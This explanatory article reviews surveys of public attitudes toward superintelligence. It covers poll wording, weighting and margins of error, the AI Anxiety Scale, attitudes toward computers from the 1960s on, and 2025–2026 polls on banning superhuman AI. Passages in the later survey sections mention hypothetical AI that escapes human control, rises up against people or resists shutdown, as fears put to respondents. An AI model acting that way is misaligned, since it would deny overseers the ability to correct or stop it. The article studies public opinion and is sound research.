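# Public attitudes toward superintelligence and the fear of being replaced by machines

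## What do surveys about machines smarter than people measure?

Superintelligence, or superhuman AI, is artificial intelligence that clearly outperforms the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. It remains hypothetical, but several companies, including Meta and OpenAI, say they intend to build it. In October 2025 hundreds of public figures signed a statement calling for a ban on its development, and in 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed a US bill that would halt such work until a new government department could oversee it. Researchers have used opinion polls, psychological questionnaires and interviews to study whether ordinary people expect and want such machines, and how much they fear losing control of them, losing work to them or becoming dependent on them.

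### Definitions

Expert-level AI is one step below superintelligence. It performs about as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, which makes it close to what others call artificial general intelligence (AGI). These terms are not everyday English, so pollsters have to decide how much to explain before asking about them, and their choices vary widely.

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, used a single phrase to describe the technology, asking a random sample of Swedes whether AI would lead to "superintelligent machines beyond human control". Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gave Americans much longer descriptions. The survey was conducted for the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. It described expert-level AI by listing seven abilities,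 including running a research project from start to finish and treating patients as well as specialist doctors do. It then defined superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks" and gave six examples, including designing better AI systems and outmanoeuvring human organisations in business or war. Respondents also read that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, and that proponents and critics disagree about whether to build either.

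When a survey question describes superintelligence at length, respondents all answer about roughly the same thing. But someone who had never thought about the subject before reading about machines that outwit armies is partly reacting to that text. If the question uses only a short phrase, respondents imagine their own version, and the pollster never learns what it was.

In the Swedish survey, about 34% expected uncontrollable superintelligent machines, but only 28% expected computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Taken literally, this is odd, since a machine that surpasses people at nearly everything intellectual should be harder to build than one that matches them at their jobs. Probably "all types of jobs" made people think of plumbing and childcare, while people uneasy about AI agreed with "beyond human control" whatever they thought of its intelligence.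 Fors Connolly and colleagues also suspect their wording, and point to a similar problem in a survey of AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at all tasks by 2047, but gave full automation of all occupations the same chance only by 2116.

Some surveys ask about superintelligence without defining it. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) explained "robots/AIs" and "large language models" to the Americans they surveyed in mid-2023, but not superintelligence. Among respondents who didn't answer "never", the median estimate was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Specialists use "AGI" and "human-level AI" almost interchangeably, and use "superintelligence" to mean something well beyond both. Many respondents were probably guessing what the terms meant from how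 they sounded.

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* covers individual tasks and doesn't use the vocabulary of superintelligence. 57% of respondents thought that in ten years AI would be better than professionals at translating languages, 32% thought so for diagnosing medical conditions, and 23% for driving cars. These questions are easier to answer sensibly, but no set of answers to them amounts to a view on superintelligence.

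### Expecting, fearing, wanting and acting

Surveys about superintelligence can measure whether people expect an outcome, fear it, want a policy about it, or care enough to act. A headline about public opposition may rest on any of these four answers, and none guarantees the next. Someone may be sure that superintelligence is coming and look forward to it, or think extinction very unlikely and still fear it. Zhang (2019), in an early American survey for the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, reported separate results for how likely people thought "high-level machine intelligence" was, whether they supported developing it, and how much harm they expected from it.

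People's feelings about AI and their expectations of it can also change separately over time. In June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 51% in August 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Over the same period, the share who expected AI to mean fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71%. Neither question mentions superintelligence, so the 52% is poor evidence of how people feel about machines that surpass them.

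Anthis and colleagues put several of these questions to the same sample. About 48% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, 52% were very or somewhat concerned that it would end the human race, and 63% supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans. Some of the ban's supporters must therefore have had another reason for it, or no definite one. The survey has less data on willingness to act, and that data concerns the treatment of AI systems. While 71% agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respect, 36% would consider joining a public demonstration against their mistreatment, and people who would consider joining a demonstration may not attend one. A percentage alone doesn't show how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, which researchers call its salience, or whether they made up their answers on the spot, which researchers call non-attitudes.

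### Panels, weights and margins of error

A poll of a thousand people can describe a country only if the pollster knows how they were selected. For a probability-based panel, the pollster draws households or individuals at random from the whole population, invites them to join, and surveys the recruits repeatedly. Each person has a known chance of selection, so the pollster can calculate how far the result might be off by chance. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) used such a panel for their April poll of 2,560 adults. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, from whom the pollster picks a group that resembles the population. Anthis and colleagues recruited their respondents through commercial panels such as Dynata and Disqo.

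Calling a survey "nationally representative" does not show which kind it is. The phrase means that the sample resembles the country on certain listed traits. Anthis and colleagues use it for their sample, and University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers (2026) use it for a sample from the vendor Bovitz-Forthright. Other surveys selected people at random. The Swedish team invited 4,046 people, of whom 25.4% answered, and warns that interest in AI may have influenced who did. Fox News (2026) drew names from a national file of registered voters, which leaves out every adult who has not registered.

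No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. If people without a degree make up 60% of adults but 45% of respondents, each respondent without one counts as 1.33 people. Pollsters often use "raking", which adjusts the weights to match the population on one trait after another, and repeats the process until all the traits match. Weighting corrects only for the traits the pollster includes. CBS News (2026), polling with YouGov, weighted by gender, age, race, education and 2024 vote. None of these measures how much people like technology, so if online panels attract people who like it, the weighted sample will still include too many of them, which could matter quite a lot in a survey about AI.

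The margin of error puts a figure on luck of the draw. At the usual 95% confidence level, and for an answer that half the sample gives, it is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n),

where n is the number of respondents. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,330 US adults from a probability-based panel, whom the centre interviewed between 17 February and 20 March 2026. The formula gives 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. But the formula assumes that every respondent counts equally, and the centre weighted its sample by age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region. Unequal weights make a sample behave like a smaller one. The design effect expresses the loss: here it is 1.68, so the 1,330 people carry about as much information as 1,330 / 1.68 ≈ 792 people in a simple random sample. The margin grows by the square root of 1.68, about 1.30, and 2.7 becomes 3.5. When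 42% of the sample expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, the figure among all adults was plausibly anywhere from 38.5% to 45.5%.

Not every pollster makes this correction. The last column below applies the simple formula to each sample.

| Poll | Respondents | Stated margin (points) | Simple formula (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 | ±3.5 | ±2.7 |
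| CBS News | 2,064 | ±2.7 | ±2.2 |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 2,560 | ±2 | ±1.9 |
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 |

Bryson Gillette weighted its sample but did not increase its margin of error to account for the weighting. Its poll looks more precise than the slightly larger CBS poll, probably because the two pollsters calculated their margins differently. A more serious problem with polls of volunteers is that the formula assumes random selection. The margin of error on an opt-in poll is at best a rough guide to how much the result would vary if the pollster repeated the poll in the same way.

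The difference between two survey figures has a wider margin of error than either figure alone. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked again in June and July 2026, the share expecting a negative impact had fallen from 41.9% to 39.5%. The 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so opinion may not have changed. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61% over the same period, far more than chance would explain.

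The margin of error is larger for small groups. The centre's first report has 115 political independents, 52% of whom expected a negative impact, and the margin for this group is about 12 points if the same design effect applies. The figure fell to 42% in the second report because it sorted the same spring respondents by party in a slightly different way, which made 162 independents.

The margin of error covers only sampling error. Question wording and order can shift answers by more than that margin, and no formula accounts for their effects.

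### The AI Anxiety Scale

Psychologists usually put many related statements to a small group, rather than one question to a whole country, and combine the answers into a score, on the theory that a feeling such as anxiety has several sides and a single item measures it badly. The most common scale in this work is the AI Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang introduced in *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence anxiety scale* (2022, online since 2019). Each of its 21 statements has seven possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so totals run from 21 to 147.

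The statements fall into four parts, and *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives a sample from each. The learning part (eight items) covers unease about mastering AI tools and keeping up with them, as in "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious". The job replacement part (six items) has a sample item about AI replacing "someone's job", which need not be the respondent's own. The sociotechnical blindness part (four items) covers what AI might do to people collectively, such as make them dependent. The AI configuration part (three items) covers whether machines that look or act like humans scare the respondent.

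The third part, "sociotechnical blindness", matters most for the study of superintelligence, but researchers interpret it least consistently. *Born to Fear the Machine?* describes it as fear of losing control over AI. Wu and Wee (2026), in *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers*, treat it as unease at systems whose decisions nobody can inspect. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*, a meta-analysis, links it to people's lack of knowledge about AI applications. *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout* assigns it three items where others count four, and interprets the configuration part as being about malfunction rather than human-like machines. Interpreting a high score for sociotechnical blindness therefore requires checking which statements produced it.

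The total score can also be misleading because the parts differ in length, and learning and job replacement supply two thirds of the points. Someone who is terrified of losing control of AI, and gives the strongest answer to all four items in the third part but the lowest answer to every other item, scores 45, while someone who gives the middle answer to all 21 items scores 84. Totals can't always be compared across studies either, because some researchers use a 16-item version and others offer five answers instead of seven.

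The scale has high internal consistency, meaning that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. The original study scored 0.96 on the usual measure, where the maximum is 1. But high consistency doesn't make a sample representative. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism* (Du, 2026) surveyed 453 music students at five Chinese institutions, reached through class groups on the messaging service WeChat. Their mean score was 83.85, almost exactly what someone would get by choosing the middle answer throughout. This is weak evidence about the Chinese public, and weaker still about anyone else. Music students are young, have yet to choose a career, and face AI systems that already compose music. The maternal and child health nurses in *Artificial intelligence anxiety and its association with willingness to receive AI-related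 training* have their own reasons for worry, which come from hospital work. Neither sample includes pensioners or lorry drivers, and because a convenience sample like Du's isn't random, a margin of error can't justify generalizing from it to the population.

Such studies are better at showing what anxiety is related to than at measuring how anxious people are. Du found that more anxious students were less optimistic about their careers (a correlation of −0.46), but a survey taken at one point in time cannot show which came first. Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, surveyed a broader sample of 1,151 adults on nine dimensions, including parts of Wang and Wang's scale.

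### Interviews

In polls and scales, respondents can only react to what the researcher thought to ask. An interviewer can find out what a person pictures on hearing the word "superintelligence", why it frightens them, and whether they were afraid before the conversation started. Interviews sometimes reveal worries that a questionnaire leaves out. Wu and Wee cite work on Chinese university teachers of English that began with interviews and identified five dimensions of AI anxiety. These include worries about students' experience and about research, which don't obviously fit into Wang and Wang's four parts.

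A few dozen conversations can show that a fear exists and how people reason about it, but not how common it is. *FOCUS POLL* (2026), by the American consultancy Slingshot Strategies, tries to show both by collecting answers in people's own words at the scale of a national poll. Someone has to sort those answers into categories before counting them, and a remark like "it's getting too smart" could fit several.

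## How did people feel about thinking machines before ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, giving many people their first conversation with an AI system. Researchers had already been asking the public about thinking machines for almost sixty years. Their evidence is uneven, but it shows which of today's fears about AI predate ChatGPT.

### The tool and the thinking machine

In 1963, when few Americans had used a computer, a national survey asked people what they thought of "electronic brain machines". Robert S. Lee published the results in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970 as *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution*. Calling computers brains was normal at the time. According to Penn State, the image of a mechanical brain helped people in the 1950s understand computers but also made them anxious, and the business-machine industry responded with a public relations campaign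 that included testimony before Congress.

*A study of attitudes about computers among faculty of three community colleges* (Agnir, 1989) reprints 17 of Lee's statements. Some describe a useful machine that speeds up scientific progress or frees people for more imaginative work. Others describe a stranger machine that "can think like a human being thinks" and has no limit to what it can do. Three of the 17 could be used in a questionnaire today with little editing: that the machines help to create unemployment, that the individual "will not count for much anymore", and that one day they "may be running our lives for us".

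Lee used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. He found two attitudes, one toward the computer as a beneficial tool and the other toward it as an awesome thinking machine. The two were independent, so people who thought computers were useful were about as likely as anyone else to be awed or unsettled by them.

Whether hope and unease about computers are independent affects how to read any poll about AI. If they were opposite ends of one scale, people who came to find computers more useful would also become less uneasy about them. If they are independent, people can remain uneasy however useful they find computers. A single score can also hide mixed feelings. Suppose a pollster adds a point for each hopeful statement a person accepts and subtracts one for each uneasy statement. Someone who accepts five of each scores zero, as does someone who accepts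 none, although the first has strong feelings in both directions and the second may never have thought about it.

Later surveys were smaller and less representative. Spinrad (1965), in *The computer and you*, reported that some computer users feared their thinking would suffer, though the heaviest users were the most convinced that they would use computers more. In 1975 the hobbyist magazine Creative Computing surveyed 843 people in the United States and Germany for its *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976). More than a third thought computers dehumanised society to some extent, and about a quarter thought computers took more jobs than they created. Young people were less optimistic than adults and felt more threatened.

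Morrison (1983), in *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, repeated Lee's work with Australian students and suggested that attitudes had become more negative. A negative factor combining fears about jobs, dehumanisation and the power of computers over people's lives explained most of the variance in his data. Because variance measures how much people differ, this shows that the students disagreed most about these fears, which could be true even if most of them were fairly relaxed. Students at one Australian university are also a poor comparison for American adults twenty years earlier.

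A survey at the same university in April 1984 shows in more detail how the two attitudes were related. Users of a new computerised library catalogue responded to fifteen statements, many of them Lee's. In *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* (1986), Noble and O'Connor analysed 271 sets of answers and found a distrust factor and an acceptance factor. The table shows how strongly some of the statements were associated with each factor, where 0 means no association and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

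| Statement (shortened) | Distrust | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Computers constantly refuse to trust their users | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| The individual will not count for much anymore | 0.61 | −0.34 |
| Computers can make important decisions better than people | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| There is no limit to what computers can do | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Computers will free people for more interesting work | −0.20 | 0.62 |

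The two statements about superior ability were associated with both the distrust and enthusiasm factors. Distrustful people were about as likely as enthusiastic people to believe that a computer could decide better than a person, so the belief alone doesn't show whether someone welcomes the prospect. But people who agreed that the individual will not count tended to be both more distrustful and less enthusiastic.

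The study can't prove that the two attitudes are independent, because Noble and O'Connor set the software to find two factors and used a technique that keeps them uncorrelated. The analysis could still have shown a single scale from friendly to hostile, with distrustful statements scoring strongly negative on acceptance, but most of those statements didn't score that way. The library users' behaviour also suggests that the attitudes are separate, since 95.6% of them accepted the new catalogue while their distrust of computers in general varied widely.

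### Whatever computers lacked

None of these questionnaires asked people what they thought made them different from a machine. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent several years observing and interviewing students, home computer owners, AI researchers and children with electronic toys, and described them in *The Second Self* (1984). The children argued over whether a toy that played noughts and crosses was alive and whether it could cheat. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had earlier found that children decide whether a thing is alive by asking whether it moves by itself. The children Turkle met asked instead about the toy's mind, for example whether it knew what it was doing.

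She also argued that people's sense of what makes humans special depends on what they compare themselves with. When they compared themselves with animals, reason was the obvious difference. Computers made reason seem less distinctive because they could calculate and play games by following rules, so many of the people she met defined humans instead by emotion, intuition or spontaneity, which computers lacked.

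This definition is comforting when machines are cold and literal, but anyone who holds it must give up part of it each time a machine gains an ability. This naturally leads to a fear of obsolescence, the sense that people no longer count because machines do better, even for someone whose job is safe.

Turkle's fieldwork shows how people reasoned but not how many reasoned that way, and some people were less troubled by computers. In December 1984 Agnir surveyed 159 teachers at three community colleges in Massachusetts. One survey statement described often feeling no more meaningful to society than "a pack of computer cards", and others concerned whether a computer might take the respondent's job or whether humans would always be in control. The teachers were generally positive about computers, and most were keen to use them in class.

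### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

The longest continuous record for the next three decades comes from the *New York Times*. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) collected the more than three million articles the newspaper published between January 1986 and May 2016, two months after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

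Fast and Horvitz pulled out every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 in all, and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated on five-point scales how relevant the paragraph was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, then ticked which hopes and fears from a list appeared in it. The hopes included better healthcare and easier work. The fears included lost jobs, military uses and loss of control, which the researchers illustrated with Skynet, the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films. An article counted as expressing a fear if at least one of its paragraphs did, and they divided each year's count of such articles by the number of AI articles that year.

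Coverage of AI grew sharply from 2009, so a plain count of fearful articles would have risen with it. Even as a share of AI articles, those expressing fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the data. Articles about harm to jobs also became more common. Yet optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout, so Lee's two attitudes could evidently coexist in a newspaper as well.

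The tripling rests on only 231 mentions of loss of control over thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. One worker's tick was enough to label a paragraph. Fast and Horvitz checked this rule by rereading every paragraph that anyone had marked as being about military uses, and found that 81% of the labels were right. Requiring two ticks eliminated the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases. If the error rate was the same for loss of control, about one label in five was wrong. The increase is probably real, but "more than triple" is not a precise measurement.

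A bigger difficulty is that newspapers mostly report what experts and famous people say, not what the public thinks. One article that Fast and Horvitz quote, from 2009, describes computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. It probably refers to a meeting at Asilomar in California, organised by a panel that Horvitz co-chaired. Another, from 2015, explains why Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were worried. These articles show that prominent people had begun to voice the fear in public. Readers may have picked it up from them, already had it, or ignored the articles.

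Fast and Horvitz tried to address this problem by checking their result against ordinary people's writing. They trained a program on the labelled paragraphs to recognise mentions of loss of control, and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The trend looked similar. But Reddit users are not representative of the public, and those who post about AI are probably responding to the same news. Later authors have dropped the distinction between news coverage and public opinion. Seth (2024), in *Public Perception of AI*, cites the study as showing that "the public had been more optimistic than pessimistic", although the workers rated only newspaper paragraphs.

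### Better than the median human

In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed American adults about AI. Zhang told the Future of Life Institute that they did this because they expected AI to affect every part of society. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and selected 2,000 who matched the population by gender, age, race and education, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance, which stopped them from trying different analyses until one looked significant.

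The survey in the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* asked about machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human does today. A system could meet this standard and still be worse than competent specialists at their own jobs, so the standard falls well short of superintelligence.

The median respondent gave such machines a 54% chance of existing by 2028 and an 88% chance by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the individual forecasts using the method of an earlier survey of AI researchers, the public's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers. The researchers were forecasting something harder, machines better than all humans at all tasks, which must explain part of the gap. Zhang and Dafoe doubt that this explains most of the gap, since Americans in a 2017 pilot also gave early dates for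 a differently defined "human-level AI".

People were split on whether to build high-level machine intelligence. 31% were in favour, 27% were against, 29% were neutral and 12% didn't know. They liked it slightly less than they liked AI in general, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

When asked about the long-run effect on humanity, 34% of respondents expected harm, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Somewhat more than a quarter expected the effect to be good, and 5% expected it to be extremely good. The 12% can't be compared directly with the 9% chance that researchers, surveyed separately, gave on average to an extremely bad outcome, because it is the share of people who picked one answer from a list, not an average probability. Someone who thought extinction had a 9% chance could easily have picked "good" as the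 likelier result. Zhang and Dafoe's format therefore can't show how many Americans considered extinction a serious possibility.

### Four hopes and four fears

In *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal gave a nationally representative UK sample eight short accounts of what AI might bring and asked how excited or concerned each made people feel. The accounts formed four pairs, each made up of a hope and the fear it could turn into. Cave and Dihal had drawn the pairs from a study of stories and speculation about intelligent machines.

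| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI helps people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose what makes them human |
| Ease: machines do the work and people are free | Obsolescence: machines do the work and nobody needs people |
| Gratification: AI supplies entertainment and company | Alienation: people prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners security and power | Uprising: AI turns its power against people |

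Ease and obsolescence both describe a world where machines have taken over the work, but they differ in whether people still have a purpose. A poll about jobs alone can miss this difference, because someone could lose a job without feeling superfluous, or keep one and feel that it no longer matters.

Only two of the eight accounts, easier lives and longer lives, excited the British respondents more than they worried them. The other two hopes made them uneasy, as did all four fears. Part of this unease is a reaction to the material, since reading about machines rising up would worry most people. But many respondents already knew the stories. They were most familiar with the accounts of automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans.

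Respondents also had very different ideas of what AI is. When Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked them to define it, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% said it meant robots. Many felt they had no influence over its development, either because companies or governments controlled it or because it would happen anyway. Readers of a survey that measures only whether people expect advanced AI could easily mistake this resignation for acceptance.

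### On the eve of ChatGPT

*Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021) concludes from surveys around the world that by 2021 more people had heard of AI, but they were still more inclined than AI researchers to think of it as human-like. A survey by Google and Ipsos in eight countries found mixed feelings about AI, as did international polls for the manufacturer 3M, which Seth summarises. In the 2020 3M poll, 60% considered AI an improvement to society and not a threat, while 64% wanted governments more involved in its ethics. In the 2022 poll, 65% called AI an exciting technology that affected their daily lives, and 47% worried that advances within five years would cost them their jobs.

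People could fear losing control, work or a purpose before any of them had used a chatbot that could write an essay. Whether more people felt this way in 2022 than in 1963 is unknown, because these studies did not use the same questions and comparable national samples throughout the period. The basis for people's answers changed after ChatGPT. Before then, Lee's respondents had to imagine a machine that could think like a person, and most of Zhang and Dafoe's relied on films, the news and a voice assistant on their phones.

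## Do people expect superintelligence, and do they want it built?

Most Americans expect someone to build machines that outperform people at almost everything, and many expect it soon. In the 2023 AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, Anthis and colleagues asked 1,099 US adults how many years away the first superintelligence was. The median guess was five years, excluding those who answered "never". Respondents could type a number or answer that superintelligence already existed or never would, but they couldn't answer "not sure", which many would probably have chosen. When the same researchers asked another sample that year whether AI could ever be sentient, 38% said they weren't sure. Some of the guesses about superintelligence therefore probably came from people with no opinion about its timing.

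The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives newer figures, from the survey of 2,000 US adults that Bryson Gillette ran for the institute in autumn 2025. Of the respondents, 49% expected superhuman AI within five years, and the same share expected expert-level AI within two. The answer options ranged from "already exists" to "never", and this time included "not sure".

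The median guess in 2023 was that superintelligence would arrive in 2028, and by 2025 the halfway point was around 2030, so the expected wait seems to have stayed at about five years. The comparison is loose, because AIMS did not define superintelligence and its median excludes the sceptics. Americans were already giving early dates in 2018, when the combined forecasts of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents implied an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026. A short forecast is therefore weak evidence that people have been following recent progress in AI.

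Few of the 2025 respondents thought that superhuman AI would quickly follow expert-level AI, although the survey's description suggested it might, so they didn't simply repeat what they had read. The dates by which half of them expected each technology are about three years apart.

About 67% of respondents thought superhuman AI would be developed, 23% thought technical limits or the government would prevent it, and 11% weren't sure. For expert-level AI, 75% expected development and 15% thought it would be prevented. For both technologies, respondents most often expected development with minimal safeguards, which hardly anyone wanted.

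### Good reasons on both sides

Respondents first read descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI, which listed abilities and named companies. The descriptions said that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI, and that Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI. Each ended with the views of proponents and critics, contrasting "many benefits" with "significant risks" for expert-level AI, and "enormous" benefits with "extreme" risks for superhuman AI. Both sides got equal space, but the stronger adjectives may have encouraged respondents to see superhuman AI as a more dramatic matter before they had thought about it.

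Bryson Gillette then asked respondents whether each of six benefits was a good or bad reason to develop superhuman AI, and whether each of six risks was a good or bad reason not to. The table combines the "very good" and "somewhat good" responses.

| Reason to build superhuman AI | Good reason | Reason not to build it | Good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving all major scientific challenges | 67% | AI becoming impossible to control | 66% |
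| Creating abundance and eliminating scarcity | 66% | Potential extinction of humanity | 66% |
| Competing with other countries | 59% | Replacing human decision-making | 65% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death | 58% | Concentrating power in whoever creates it | 65% |
| Exploring and colonising space | 56% | Improving beyond human intervention | 64% |
| Expanding human capabilities and consciousness | 53% | Transforming human society and values | 61% |

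Between 65% and 67% of respondents called the leading reasons on each side good. The same people rated both lists, and 67% accepted the argument from science while 66% accepted the argument from extinction. These shares add up to 133%, so at least 33% of respondents must have accepted both.

These ratings don't show whether people want superhuman AI, because someone can see good reasons both for and against building it and favor either side. The ratings also don't measure how likely people think each outcome is. Extinction would be a good reason not to build almost anything, so the 66% is poor evidence of how likely people think it is. The ratings may differ in strength, though. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, most respondents called extinction and loss of control a "very good reason" not to build superhuman AI,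 the strongest answer available.

Oddly, 23% of respondents called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some of them presumably think extinction is too unlikely to worry about. Others may have misread the scale, since someone in a hurry could easily tick "very bad" to mean that extinction would be very bad. The other ratings fit this explanation, because the share answering "bad" was between 22% and 24% for all six risks, even though the risks were different, while it varied from 13% to 23% for the benefits. If many people did misread the scale, the survey understates how many accept the arguments against developing superhuman AI.

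The benefits of expert-level AI were more popular. 83% thought that curing diseases was a good reason to build it, while 58% thought the same about superhuman AI ending disease, ageing and death. These benefits are very different, and plenty of people who want a cure for cancer don't want to live forever, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that people prefer the weaker technology. Only competition with other countries appeared on both lists in nearly the same form, and it was rated about equally, at 60% for expert-level AI and 59% for superhuman AI. Part of the difference in support may therefore come from the grander promises made for superhuman AI. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research surveyed about 2,000 Americans on Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia, and that respondents didn't find those visions desirable.

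### The 64% and the 30%

Respondents also said whether and how superhuman AI should be developed. Thirty percent thought it should never happen, and 34% thought it should happen only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Bryson Gillette calls these two groups, 64% in total, "not bought in". Another 16% were "bought in", meaning they would leave development to normal business processes or have it happen as quickly as possible. A further 16% fell in between.

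People were less strict about expert-level AI. 17% wanted nobody ever to develop it and 40% wanted proof of safety first, while 17% were bought in. (The summary at the front of the survey report puts this last group at just under one in ten, which doesn't match the tables.)

The 64% is a reasonable estimate of how many Americans opposed building superhuman AI under the conditions of 2025, but it includes the 34% who wanted proof first, who did not necessarily reject the technology itself. Adding that 34% to the 16% who already supported superhuman AI gives 50% who would accept it at some point. How cautious the people who wanted proof are depends on what they would count as proof, which the survey option didn't specify. Someone who would trust a company's own tests could have chosen it, and so could someone who would wait decades for scientists to agree.

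Of those surveyed, 67% thought superhuman AI would be developed and 64% didn't support it, so at least 31% expected something they didn't support. This resembles the resignation that Cave, Coughlan and Dihal found in Britain before ChatGPT, when many people felt they had no influence over AI.

The Future of Life Institute had an interest in the larger number. It released the survey alongside the October 2025 statement it had organised, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The survey's unusual label, "not bought in", closely matches the second condition. Transformer, which reported on both, discloses that the institute donates to its publisher. None of this makes the answers false, and readers can judge the descriptions respondents were given, because the published report includes them.

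The survey also shows how much answers depend on the format of the question. In one part, respondents rated several approaches to advanced AI separately, so they could support more than one. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and regulation like that of pharmaceuticals had about as much. Regulation like that of software, which is presumably much lighter, came third, ahead of an immediate pause until developers could prove safety, which 64% supported. Many people must have supported approaches that no government could adopt together.

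The institute's headline figure, that only 5% of Americans favour fast, unregulated development, comes from a question where people had to choose one answer. When respondents rated unrestricted development separately, 39% of those who knew least about current AI supported it. This group made up 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone were almost 6% of all respondents. Total support must therefore have been higher than 5%, although it was clearly a minority view.

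### Support for a single proposal

When pollsters describe a single proposal and ask people whether they support it, a majority often says yes. In the 2023 wave of AIMS, for example, 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AGI, yet this was the least popular of the five bans Anthis and colleagues asked about. More people supported bans on robot-human hybrids (72%), AI-enhanced humans (71%), sentient AI (70%) and data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human systems (64%). Respondents seem to have been willing to ban most things that sounded strange, and their support for banning superintelligence may have been partly the same general reaction.

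In the same wave, 71% agreed with a statement supporting government regulation that slows AI development, but only 49% said that AI development was too fast. At face value, more than a fifth of the sample wanted the government to slow AI development even though they hadn't called it too fast. Some may have wanted regulation for other reasons and accepted the delay. Others may have agreed only because people tend to agree with survey statements, especially on subjects they know little about.

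Arguments for or against a proposal made less difference to support. Anthis and colleagues asked about the six-month pause on some AI development that the Future of Life Institute called for in its March 2023 open letter. Support was 69% when the question presented the case in favour and 66% when it presented the critics' case.

In September 2026 Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and would permanently prohibit superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans.

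This is more than twice the 30% who wanted a permanent halt to superhuman AI a year earlier. Opinion may have hardened since then, and the poll came out just after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. But the questions were also very different. The poll combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so anyone who liked only the pause had to accept or reject both. The bill also defines superintelligent systems as ones that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. Someone could support banning those systems and still want equally capable ones that can be shut down.

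Data for Progress, Sanders and Casar are all progressive, and Common Dreams describes its own coverage as progressive. All of them would like the bill to look popular. The majority among Republicans is harder to attribute to party loyalty, since Sanders and Casar are not popular on the right, although respondents may not have known who wrote the bill.

*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a third poll, from late September 2026, in which 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The survey described such AI as outdoing people at almost everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. This definition is much shorter than the one in the 2025 survey and does not cover whether the machine would obey.

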